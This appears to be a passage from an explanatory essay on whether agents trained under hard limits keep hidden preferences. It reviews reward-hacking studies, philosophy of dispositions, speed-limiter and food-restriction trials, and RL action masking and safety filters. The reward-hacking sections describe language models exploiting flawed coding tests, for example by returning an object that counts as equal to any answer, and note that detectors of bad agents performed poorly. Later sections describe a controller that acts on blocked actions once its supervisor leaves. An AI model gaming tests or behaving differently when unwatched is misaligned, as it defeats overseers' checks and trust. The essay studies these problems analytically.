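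The COVID agents with larger networks also changed strategy. They imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The proxy reward left out the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

These results show that small agents can be a poor guide to large ones, but they don't show what a single agent does when its bound loosens, because Pan and colleagues trained a separate agent for each network size. They also tested a limited number of sizes, so a very steep change would look the same as a break. In C's jump the agent's own score barely changes, whereas Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward rose rapidly at the transitions. One possible explanation is that larger networks could carry out strategies that smaller ones couldn't, which would make this a case of options that exist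 only past a threshold.

Another of their tests is closer to loosening a hard bound. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration the agent proposed to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so a smaller step gave the agent finer control. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. They didn't describe this decline as a phase transition.

Pan and colleagues also cautioned that phase transitions come with little warning. They tried to detect bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent that had a small or medium-sized network. Every detector they tested did badly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of rating a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

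Later studies disagree about whether reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, gets worse with capability. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that it does, because a simple reward score has blind spots and optimisation pushes models to exploit them. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found the opposite. Strong and weak models both did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though even the strongest models had one. The gap also reflects ordinary incompetence, since a weak model may write brittle code that passes the visible tests without trying to exploit them.

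Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide newer evidence on warning signs in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a language model to write programs, using a flawed set of tests as the reward. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to any answer. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. The share of solutions that exploited the flaws approached 65%, and most of the increase came in the last sixty steps.

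The researchers also questioned the model at various points in training. It became better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit them. All three improvements came before hacking was frequent, and the scores helped predict which versions would later hack heavily. Testing related abilities as well as the behaviour itself can therefore give early signs of a sharp change.

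In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues changed the reward partway through training. Rewarding the model according to the complete tests suppressed its hacking but left the underlying ability intact, and hacking quickly returned when they went back to rewarding it according to the flawed tests. This resembles lifting a bound, although the model could have submitted hacks throughout and had only lost the reward for them.

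How strongly legitimate solutions are rewarded also affects when hacking returns. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied language models that returned to hacking after a period of solving problems legitimately. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, and reduced the limit from 50 to 10 in stages. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. Similarly, lowering C's small peak from 6 to 3 would make its behaviour jump at a cap of 13 instead of 16.

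In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy reward is used. Raising n is a cleaner way to widen an agent's options, because the model and the proxy reward stay the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how the true reward changed as n increased. In some cases it rose and then fell, and in others it fell from the start. In a few, it fell or stayed flat at low and middle values of n, then rose suddenly at higher ones.

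## Can an agent have a preference it was never able to act on?

The claim's second premise is that there is a fact about what the agent would choose beyond the bound. This is true of agents A to D because their utility functions are defined to assign values even to numbers they could never choose. A controller that learned under a limit comes with no such function, so the premise needs an argument in its case.

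### Masks and finks

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and philosophers disagree about what its fragility consists in. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) starts from the simplest answer, that something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it received the stimulus. A fragile glass is one that would break if struck. By this standard, a controller behind a limit of 10 isn't disposed to run the motor at 100, even if it constantly proposes 100, because the motor would never receive more than 10.

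Lewis rejects this analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the main counterexamples. Johnston (1992) and Bird (1998) discussed a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. It wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. The packing masks the fragility by blocking the process that would lead from the blow to the break, without changing the glass itself. Martin (1994) described a live wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. He called the device an electro-fink, and a disposition that vanishes in the conditions that would reveal it is called finkish. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker would do the same job.

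A clip changes the command that reaches the motor but leaves the controller as it is. If the controller has stopped learning, it will output 100 again in the same situation, and once the clip is removed, 100 will reach the motor.

Lewis argues that an object can have a disposition even if something would stop it from showing. He imagines a sorcerer who likes one particular glass and will cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. Until then, the glass is an exact copy of the others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis assumes that two things with the same internal makeup, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, and concludes that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too.

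With software, an engineer can make the duplicate. She copies the controller's weights, connects the copy to a simulated motor with no clip, and sees what it sends. If the copy sends 100, the original is disposed to send 100 when it receives the same inputs. An agent that can observe its own limit complicates the test, because the copy and the original then receive different inputs. The test doesn't avoid the first premise, since she has lifted the bound for the copy, but it shows that the question had an answer before anyone changed the original.

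Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They say the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Likewise, the clipped controller would not be disposed to run the motor at 100, only to run it at 100 without the clip. An engineer who is about to remove the clip can accept either description, since both give the same prediction about what the controller will do next.

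It matters more whether the obstacle lies outside the agent or inside it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird deny that an agent's contrary dispositions merely mask a straightforward disposition to follow a rule, because some of those contrary dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the agent. By the same reasoning, a language model trained to refuse doesn't have a masked disposition to help with break-ins, but a model that would help if its output weren't filtered does. Several philosophers dispute the general principle behind this argument. The argument is also weaker if a little more training would remove the refusals, because they would then hardly be permanent.

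Dispositions can also come in degrees. Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. That suits learned agents, which might exceed an old limit in 2% of situations or in 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a principled way to measure such proportions, since there are infinitely many possible cases and some should count for more than others. An engineer who picks 100 situations in which to test the unclipped copy is deciding, without a principled basis, which cases count and how much.

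### When lifting the bound creates the preference

Finkish cases arise if the agent keeps learning after the bound is lifted. Suppose a controller would, without further training, climb from 10 to 100 in small steps over an hour. At 15 the motor starts to overheat, the reward falls, and training pushes the controller back down. The controller was disposed to reach 100 when the limit was lifted, but training removed that disposition during the climb. Lewis describes the same structure in dispositions that act through a gradual process, such as a build-up of charge or of tiny cracks, which stops partway if the disposition disappears. He adds that the disposition to begin the process isn't finkish, and the engineer would see this controller start to climb above 10.

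The reverse case is a bigger problem for the claim about hidden preferences. Lewis notes that the lack of a disposition can also be finkish, when the stimulus that would test for the disposition also produces it. A controller with no tendency to exceed 10 might try 11 at random once it can, collect more reward, and gradually learn to go up to 100. An engineer who checked a week later and found the motor running at 100 might conclude that the controller had preferred this all along, even though it learned the preference only because she lifted the limit.

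An experimenter can test whether a controller already had a disposition or would only acquire it after the bound was lifted by freezing its weights before removing the bound. A controller that already had the disposition will then show it, at least if the right situation comes up, while one that still had to learn it will keep behaving as before.

### Goals and habits

A disposition can be masked only if it exists. On Lewis's revised analysis, a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that, if retained for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. He calls this property the causal basis. In a glass it's presumably something about the molecular structure, and in a clipped agent it would have to be something that leads to proposals beyond the bound.

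A planning agent could plausibly have a preference it was never able to act on. Suppose a controller stores the goal "turn the motor as fast as possible" and a model of how the motor responds, and searches the permitted settings for the one that best serves the goal. With a limit of 10, it has only ever searched settings up to 10. But under its goal any faster speed is better than any slower one, so the same search over settings up to 100 would return 100, assuming its model predicts that the motor turns fastest there. The controller's preference for the higher setting is therefore as well defined as its goal, even though it has never acted on that preference.

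What this controller does after the bound is lifted also depends on its beliefs. If its model predicts that anything above 50 will burn out the motor, it will choose 50. If it has no information that the limit has changed, it may keep searching only up to 10. Guala, a philosopher of economics, defines preferences as belief-dependent dispositions, which can have different causal bases in different agents.

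A different controller might be just a table with three entries: 4 for a light load, 7 for a medium one and 10 for a heavy one. It learned these entries by trial and error under the limit, and it sends whichever one matches the load. Nothing in it compares 10 with 100. If the engineer raises the limit and leaves learning off, it will keep sending 10 under a heavy load. This behaviour doesn't show that it prefers 10 to 100, because it has no ranking that includes 100.

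The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that people don't have complete preferences and don't need them, since someone who knows which of five options they like best doesn't have to rank the other four. It also distinguishes two kinds of gap. Some can close in only one way, because a complete ranking already exists and reflection or calculation would reveal it. The planner's gap at 100 is of this kind. Other gaps can close in several ways, and the outcome is "genuinely undetermined" until something closes them. If the controller with the table starts learning again, it might, from the same table, either try 11 first, get a good result and go higher, or try 60 first, wreck the motor, and never go above 10 again, even with a new motor.

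Other gaps can't close because the agent has no way to compare the alternatives. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. A hard bound can hide such a gap. Suppose a controller's goal lists speed and quietness without specifying how to trade one against the other, and the motor is silent up to the limit of 10 and gets louder above it. Up to the limit, the two aims never conflict, so the missing rule makes no difference. Above it, the goal no longer determines a choice, and the controller's behaviour will depend on some detail of its programming, such as which aim is listed first.

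A neural network that has learned a policy by trial and error falls somewhere between the planner and the table. Since it returns a number for any input, it has a disposition, in a minimal sense, in every situation it can take as input. Whether that disposition counts as a preference depends on how we define the term.

### Choices and states of mind

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. On the simplest version of this approach, called revealed preference, X counts as at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent has chosen X from a set of options that also contained Y. A controller that has always been limited to settings from 0 to 10 has never chosen from a set containing 100, so its record reveals no preference between 10 and 100. Someone who holds that preferences are nothing more than actual choices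 should conclude that the controller has no such preference.

Economists usually count hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. They describe an agent by a choice function, which specifies what the agent would choose from every possible set of options, including sets it is never offered. By this definition, the agent prefers 100 if it would choose 100 from the wider range, but the log shows only its choices from sets within the bound.

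If an agent is consistent, its choices under the bound rule out some choices after the bound is lifted. A standard consistency requirement, property α, is that an agent willing to choose an option from a large set is also willing to choose it from any smaller set that includes it. Suppose an agent can pick any number from 0 to 10 and always picks 6. If it picked 8 from the range 0 to 100, property α would require it to be willing to pick 8 from 0 to 10 as well, which it never does. So once the bound is lifted, a consistent agent either stays at 6, like agent D, or goes above 10, like agent C.

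People can have understandable reasons to reverse a choice between two options when a third becomes available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because of what the offer reveals about the friend. Lifting a bound may also give an agent information. An agent that can tell its limit has gone might infer that its task has changed, or that nobody is checking, and then behave differently even within the old range.

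Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices. Dietrich and List (2012) defend this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and compare such states to electrons, which scientists accept as real although they can't observe them directly. On this view, if an agent never had the opportunity to choose 100, we have less evidence about its preference, but the preference itself is unchanged. People clearly can have preferences they were never able to act on. For example, someone with a lottery ticket prefers the first prize to the second but never gets to choose between them.

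The mentalist view of preference doesn't automatically apply to machines. According to the encyclopedia, mentalists distinguish agents with states of mind, such as humans and perhaps higher animals, from machines, plants and institutions, whose behaviour can look like choice without a preference behind it. A mentalist would therefore say that the motor controller has no hidden preference. That only settles whether the word "preference" applies, and the engineer still has a problem because the motor may burn out once the bound is lifted.

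Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, and count it as real if the best theory of that behaviour requires it. This is a more useful test. Attributing one goal to the planner explains its settings at caps of 8, 9 and 10 and predicts its setting at 100. Attributing a wish for more to the controller with the table explains nothing further, because the three entries already account for everything it does.

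So far, saying that the agent "prefers" 100 has meant that it would choose 100 if both options were available, which is closest to Guala's view of preferences as dispositions. By that standard, the second premise holds if something already inside the agent determines what it would choose, and fails if only further learning or an accident of the weights would determine the choice.

### Sour grapes

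An agent may still lose a settled preference if a hard bound keeps it from acting on that preference for long. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of adaptive preferences, which change to fit what an agent can get. A person might deliberately try to want less, as a Buddhist does, but the fox's desires change through a causal process it neither chooses nor notices. If hard bounds regularly changed agents' preferences in this way, the third premise would fail, because the wish for 100 would have faded by the time anyone lifted the limit.

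The term "adaptive preference" covers cases like that of the fox in the fable, which wanted the grapes before it gave up on them. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* also applies the term to preferences an agent first forms in response to its feasible options. This broader sense is the relevant one for an agent limited from the start, which had no earlier preference to lose.

Neither version shows whether the adaptation would last. If an agent's preferences keep adjusting to what is feasible, they will adjust again when the limit rises, and a fox given a ladder may decide that the grapes are sweet after all. If the preferences adjusted once and then became fixed, the fox will stay content without the grapes even when it can reach them. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* argues that existing formal theories of preference change do not adequately capture the phenomenon.

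The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 1992 that in adaptive preference formation the agent downgrades a particular thing without reconsidering whether things of that type are desirable, whereas someone who deliberately reshapes their character can also change the reasons behind the ranking. This distinction helps a little with prediction, because a fox that still likes sweet grapes and has only downgraded this bunch seems more likely to want them again once they are within reach than a fox that no longer cares for grapes.

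Elster and his critics mostly argue about what adaptive preferences are worth. Elster thinks they undermine the utilitarian idea that it's right to satisfy people's desires, since anything we do will satisfy desires that adapt without limit. Bruckner replies that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. But if an agent is content with 10 because it makes sense not to chase what it can't have, it loses that reason once it can have 100, so its contentment under the bound may not predict what it does afterwards.

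Reactance theory, from psychology, predicts the opposite, that people resent a restriction on their freedom and want the forbidden thing more. Which effect dominates is an empirical question, and in some studies researchers restricted people and then lifted the restriction.

### Drivers after the speed limiter

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports four British trials of intelligent speed adaptation, a system that knows the local speed limit and keeps the car within it. Drivers in and around Leeds and Leicestershire each used a car fitted with the system for six months. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 kilometres.

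While the system was on, people drove a significantly smaller share of their distance above the limit on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph. After it went off, speeding returned. Across the four trials, speeding showed no overall reduction between the first month and the last, although some individual trials showed a lasting effect. *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*, a later summary of the research in World Highways, reports that behaviour reverted to that of the first month.

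The speeds recorded with the system on look like the censored data described earlier. The distribution hardly changed below the limit, and the speeds that would have been higher clustered around it. This is what one would expect if the limiter masked the drivers' habits without changing them, and the habits lasted through four months of driving this way.

In the questionnaires, however, the drivers' intention to speed was significantly lower at the end of the six months than before they received the cars, and they were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner. In one of the four trials, according to *Results of Field Trial 4*, the lower intention lasted into the final month on urban and residential roads but not on motorways. Across the trials as a whole, though, drivers were also more likely than before to believe that speeding would make them feel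 good.

Someone who defines preferences by choices would conclude that the limiter left the drivers' preferences unchanged. A mentalist who trusts the questionnaires would say that the preferences shifted, partly in opposite directions. The stated intentions deserve only modest weight as predictions, because at the start of the trials they explained 11% of the variation in how much people sped.

The limiter was not quite a hard bound. Drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by pressing the accelerator to the floor, and it allowed speeds slightly above the limit so that cars could cope with hills. The trials were more informative than they would have been with a hard bound, because the override let researchers see some of the preference for speed while the limiter was still on. Drivers who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode the system more than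 those who hadn't.

*Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005) describes a Dutch field test that came closer to a hard bound. For six weeks, 120 drivers used a system designed to prevent them from exceeding local speed limits. A major aim was to find out whether drivers accepted the system, which is a separate question from how they drive after it is removed.

### Children and forbidden snacks

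In 1999, Fisher and Birch provided the first experimental evidence on restricted snacks. They found that limiting children's access to a tasty food made the children choose it more, eat more of it and respond to it more strongly. *Do not eat the red food!* (2007) banned some children from eating one food in the first phase of an experiment, then tested for overeating in the second. The children's desire for the food rose significantly under the ban and stayed constant in a group with no ban. In the second phase, the groups did not differ significantly in how much of the food they ate, but it made up a larger share of what the restricted children ate.

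*From the Garden of Eden to the land of plenty* (Jansen, Mulkens and colleagues, 2008) found that restricting fruit, not just sweets, led children to eat more of it.

Results for adults are mixed. In the two studies in *Forbidden fruit*, people thought about a food more when researchers either required them to avoid it or encouraged them to choose to. Their desire for it rose only when avoidance was compulsory, as reactance theory predicts, and they didn't overeat it afterwards. *Communicating eating-related rules* compared a restrictive rule with a suggestion, and both were equally effective at keeping people from eating during a first task. When everyone could then eat M&M's freely, people given the restrictive rule ate more than those given the suggestion and more than a control group.

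These experiments followed people only into a later phase of the same study, so they measure a rebound rather than a settled change. Longer studies can't easily separate cause from effect. Eating Disorders Review describes one that followed 197 girls at ages 5, 7 and 9 and linked restrictive feeding by their mothers to eating without hunger. But mothers may restrict snacks because a daughter is already keen on them. Birch, who led that research, says in the University of Georgia's *Restricted refreshments* that parents respond to their children as well as the other way round. The same article reports that in a Pennsylvania State University experiment, the children most motivated by food reacted most strongly to restriction.

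Reactance also requires a person to notice the restriction and mind it. A motor controller that receives no information about its limit can't do either, so the rebound in these experiments is poor evidence about how the controller would behave once the limit is lifted.

### People who were free first

All these people had habits or tastes before the researchers restricted them. The drivers were between 22 and 60 years old and spent the first month of the trial without a limiter, so once it was switched off they could return to a way of driving they already knew. The children wanted the snacks before the ban. Humans are born liking sweetness, so even a child who has never tasted sugar will probably enjoy it, but an artificial agent need not have any equivalent inborn preference.

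The speed-limiter trials are therefore good evidence that an established preference can persist through four months of an external limit. They provide little evidence on whether a preference forms under a limit that was there from the beginning. A closer test would put learner drivers in limited cars from their first lesson, remove the limiter a year later, and compare them with learners who never had one, though even the limited learners would have seen other people speed.

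How far the comparison holds for an artificial agent depends on how the agent was trained. A controller that trained freely for a month and then spent a year behind a clip is roughly like the drivers in Leeds, with old habits that the clip may have masked. If the clip was there from the first step of training, the controller has no such habits, and any preference for 100 must come from a goal that extends past the limit or from whatever the learning algorithm stored about proposals that the clip reduced.

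## What learning algorithms store about blocked actions

Suppose an engineer trains two motor controllers from scratch with the setting always capped at 10. The first controller's reward is agent C's utility, which has a small peak at 6 and a tall one at 50. The second's is agent D's utility, which has only the peak at 6. The two rewards are equal at every setting from 0 to 10, so if the reward depends on the setting that reaches the motor, the same action earns both controllers the same reward. If they also start with the same weights and make the same random choices during training, they end up identical. They will still behave identically if the engineer then freezes their weights and removes the cap.

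A controller trained like this can't have learned a preference for 50 from C's reward, whereas a planner that stores the goal itself has a goal that already covers 50. Once the cap is gone, the trained controller's output depends on how the bound entered training, especially on which action the algorithm credited with each reward.

### Masked actions

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a very small example. An agent chooses once among four actions, a0 to a3, and receives a reward of 1 whichever it picks. Its policy has one score per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. All four logits start at 1, so each action starts with a probability of 0.25.

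A policy gradient algorithm makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. With softmax, the chosen action's logit rises by 1 minus its probability and every other logit falls by its own probability, all multiplied by the reward and a step size. If four actions are equally likely and the agent picks a0, the update before this scaling is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. The logit of a2 falls even though the agent has never tried a2, because a0 can only become more likely if the other actions become less likely.

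If a mask blocks a2, it replaces a2's logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and choosing a0 gives the update [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The third entry is zero because the policy's own logit for a2 no longer affects the output. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy.

So a2's logit is still 1 after this update, and further updates would not change it. With a step size of 1, the other logits are now 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67. If the engineer removed the mask now, the agent would choose a2 about 23% of the time, compared with 16% each for a1 and a3. a2 would rank second only because the update lowered the logits of a1 and a3 but left a2's unchanged.

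An engineer can also implement the mask carelessly, by drawing the action from the masked probabilities but calculating the update from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. The update is then [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] again, so a2 becomes less likely each time. With a reward of −1, all the signs would flip and a2 would become more likely. The change in a2's logit therefore depends on the rewards for the permitted actions. Many algorithms first subtract the average reward, which makes these changes cancel out on average. In Huang and Ontañón's tests on a simple strategy game, naive masking scored well on most maps, but the policy changed far more between updates.

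Real policies rarely have a separate logit for every situation. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse policies that calculate each action's logit by multiplying features of the current state by that action's weights. If a mask always blocks an action, its weights get no updates, but all actions share the features, which keep changing during training. Suppose the features in some state are (1, 2) and the blocked action's weights are (0.5, 0.25), which gives a logit of 1. If training on the permitted actions changes the features to (3, 1), the blocked action's logit rises to 1.75.

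This sharing is more likely to affect an action that the mask blocks in some states and permits in others. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, including descending a staircase. Masked agents learned to descend with a probability of roughly 0.5 to 1 when standing on a staircase. But their networks computed very similar features for states where an action was possible and states where it wasn't, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more, because the mask had removed any need to tell them apart. Such a network is likely to score descending highly away from staircases too, which fits the finding that these agents' performance collapsed without the mask.

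The same sharing had large effects when the researchers trained agents without a mask. Early on, the agents tried to descend in places with no staircase, and training made descending less likely. The probability of descending on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, although descending was useful there. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this probability falls at least exponentially until the agent first reaches a staircase. Learning in one place can therefore change the probability of an action in another by orders of magnitude, without any evidence about what the action would do there.

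To fix this, they trained the network to predict which actions the mask would permit, as well as to play the game. This cut the correlation to about 0.4. The network then had information about where the mask applied, but still none about what a blocked action would be worth.

### Credit for the executed action

Q-learning, another common family of algorithms, directly estimates the value of each action, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually proposes the action with the highest estimate.

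Langlois and Everitt study Q-learning in what they call a modified-action Markov decision process. This is the standard model of reinforcement learning plus the function described earlier that gives the probability of each executed action. After every step, their version of the algorithm updates the entry for the action that was actually carried out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (1/N) × (R + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

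Here a is the executed action, R the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and N the number of times the agent has executed a in state s. The maximum runs over all actions b.

If every action is executed infinitely often in every state, the estimates of Q(s, a) provably converge to the values the actions would have without the bound. The agent therefore learns the policy that would be best if the bound didn't exist. This happens because the bound affects how often an action is executed, while Q(s, a) measures only what follows when it is.

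Suppose a controller can propose a motor setting of 10 or 100 and receives a reward equal to the motor's actual setting. When it proposes 100, a supervisor switches the motor off 95% of the time, which gives a reward of 0. If the controller's estimates count only the immediate reward, they converge to 0 for off, 10 for a setting of 10 and 100 for a setting of 100. The controller therefore keeps proposing 100 and receives 5 on average, although it could receive 10 by proposing 10. If the supervisor leaves, the controller runs the motor at 100 straight away. Its estimate for 100 was already accurate because 5% of its proposals of 100 got through.

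A bound that always blocks 100 violates the proof's condition. Random exploration doesn't help, because the bound also blocks random proposals of 100. Langlois and Everitt point out that epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually proposes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, can't guarantee that every action gets executed. If 100 is never executed, the entry for 100 keeps its initial value.

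That value can determine which setting the controller prefers. If the entry for 100 starts at 0, the controller settles on 10 and keeps choosing it after the supervisor leaves. Engineers sometimes start all the entries high to encourage an agent to try every action. If the entries start at 200, those for off and 10 soon fall to their true values, but the entry for 100 stays at 200. The controller then proposes 100 almost every time, and each time the supervisor switches the motor off. The two cases have the same reward and the same bound, and differ only in the starting values the engineer chose.

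An untested entry can also affect what the agent does within the bound, because the maximum in the update includes blocked actions. With γ = 0.9, an entry of 200 adds 180 to the estimated value of any permitted action that leads to that state. The agent would then favour a state because of an action it can't take there. An engineer can prevent this by taking the maximum over permitted actions only, but the untested entry will still affect the agent's choices once she lifts the bound.

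Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which extends what it has learned to nearby cases. If settings of 8, 9 and 10 have earned rewards of 8, 9 and 10, the network may estimate 100 for a setting of 100, or its estimates may level off or fall. There is no data from the blocked settings to correct these estimates. A controller with a high estimate for 100 would be disposed to choose it, but that estimate would be an extrapolation, and the motor might burn out at 60.

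### Credit for the proposed action

Other algorithms attach the reward to the action the policy proposed. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from data the current policy generated, need to do this. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone experiments, each training record contained the state, the proposed action, and the reward and next state that resulted from the corrected action. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from another policy's data, can store either the proposed action or the corrected one.

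With a clip at 10, proposals of 10 and 100 get the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing, because many proposals lead to the same executed action. When an action has several parts, clipping one part removes only some of the information. If a drone's forward tilt is capped at 10 and its sideways tilt is not, proposals of (12, 3) and (100, 3) both become (10, 3), but (12, 4) becomes (10, 4), so the agent can still learn how far to tilt sideways.

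Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training behind such a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns about it only through its effects. The other treats it as the last step of the policy and calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. With a clip, the executed action changes by the same amount as the proposal below the cap and doesn't change at all above it. Suppose the cap is 10 and the best setting is 7, but a controller of the second kind starts out proposing 100 with no random variation. The motor runs at 10, and training leaves the proposal at 100. After the clip is removed, the controller sends 100 to the motor, although the reward never favoured a setting above 7.

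The first approach can have a similar problem, but it relies on a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each proposal. These estimates are approximate and may still rise or fall above the cap. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage in the second approach, though with suitable fixes that approach could match or outperform the first. Under mild assumptions, both approaches have the same best achievable values.

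When proposals vary randomly, training pushes their average past the cap. Suppose a controller earns a reward equal to the motor's setting, and its proposals vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If the average proposal is 10, half the proposals fall below the cap of 10 and the motor's average setting is 9.6. If the average proposal is 12, the motor's average setting is 9.99. Raising the average proposal past the cap therefore increases the reward, but the gain fades once nearly every proposal is above the cap. A controller that proposes 13 may have learned only to reach 10 reliably.

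This limits what an engineer can learn from a log of proposals. If agents A and B know their own utility functions and ignore the clip, she can use the log to tell them apart. But if she trained two controllers on A's and B's utilities behind a clip and credited the rewards to their proposals, both would drift in their proposals a little way past 10 and slow down there. Neither controller would receive the information that distinguishes an ideal of 10.5 from a preference for more.

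The indifference also depends on which action the bound substitutes. A clip or projection picks the nearest permitted action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes another approach, action replacement, in which the substitute may be a random permitted action or a fail-safe controller's output. Suppose a bound replaces 100 with a random setting between 0 and 10. A controller with B's utility then earns 5 on average by proposing 100, versus 10 for proposing 10, so it learns to avoid proposing 100. A fail-safe that switches the motor off would discourage the proposal even more.

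In the survey's own tests, on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. But the controller that learned to avoid 100 did so because of what the bound substituted for it. If the controller keeps training after the bound is lifted, a single random try at 100 will earn 100, and the avoidance may not last.

### Penalties for being corrected

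The most common remedy for aliasing is to deduct points whenever the filter has to step in. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use

reward for training = R(x, u_applied) − α‖u_proposed − u_corrected‖²

where x is the state, u_applied is the action that reaches the drone, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The last term is the squared distance between what the policy proposed and what the filter allowed.

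If a motor controller's reward is the motor's setting minus the penalty, with a cap of 10 and α = 0.1, proposing 10 earns 10, proposing 12 earns 9.6 and proposing 100 earns −800. All three proposals run the motor at 10, but the learning algorithm no longer receives the same reward for each. The further a proposal is above the cap, the more the controller gains by lowering it. In theory, the best policy never proposes an action the filter would correct, because it can propose the corrected action itself and avoid the penalty.

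Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that, in practice, nothing guarantees that the trained policy will always propose safe actions, and that the penalty weight α affects how it behaves. One reason is that the squared penalty is tiny near the cap. A proposal of 10.1 loses only 0.001 points when α is 0.1. If the controller's proposals vary with a standard deviation of 1, its best average proposal is about 10.9 when α is 0.1, which is above the cap, and about 9.8 when α is 1, which is below it.

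A heavier penalty can make agents perform worse. With the filter on, the simulated drone tracked its course best when α was 1, scoring 214 out of 250, and its score fell to 202 when α was 100. Huang and Ontañón saw a larger drop in their strategy game when they replaced the mask with a penalty for each invalid action. With a penalty of 1 point, agents scored zero or close to it on every map, apparently because the penalty discouraged them from exploring, while masked agents scored 40 on all four maps.

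What a controller learns also depends on whether the penalty grows with the size of the correction. If the cap is 10, a constant penalty for every correction makes 10 better than 12 but leaves 12 and 100 equally bad, so it gives a controller far above the cap no information about which way to move. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none.

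A penalised controller learns that proposing blocked actions brings a penalty. If the engineer freezes its weights and removes the filter, it will tend to stay inside the old limit. That makes a correction penalty the most direct way of turning an external limit into part of the policy. But the controller doesn't learn from the penalty what a setting of 100 would do to the motor, and it is penalised only in situations where it proposes blocked actions. If training continues after the filter is gone, there are no corrections to penalise, and the controller can move to higher settings.

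### Why the best bounded policy isn't unique

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make an agent worse at its task, though engineers have often worried that it does. The proof covers a perfect filter, which never lets through an action that could lead to a failure, now or later, and never changes a safe action. It assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter and the environment don't change over time.

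The proof compares an agent that may choose only safe actions with one that may propose any action but acts through the filter. Every proposal by the second agent results in a safe action, and it can take any safe action by proposing it. Both agents therefore have the same possible outcomes in every state, so their best total reward is the same. A standard learning algorithm that converges without a filter will also converge with one, provided its usual conditions hold, such as enough exploration.

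The theorem is about the policy and the filter together. In the filtered problem, the reward for a proposal a is r(s, φ(s, a)), where φ(s, a) is the filter's output action. The proposal affects the outcome only through φ(s, a). If 10 is the best safe setting and the filter clips 100 to 10, then a policy that always proposes 10, one that always proposes 100, and one that picks at random between them all achieve the best possible score. They would behave very differently without the filter, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find one rather than another. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the policy with the same filter used in training.

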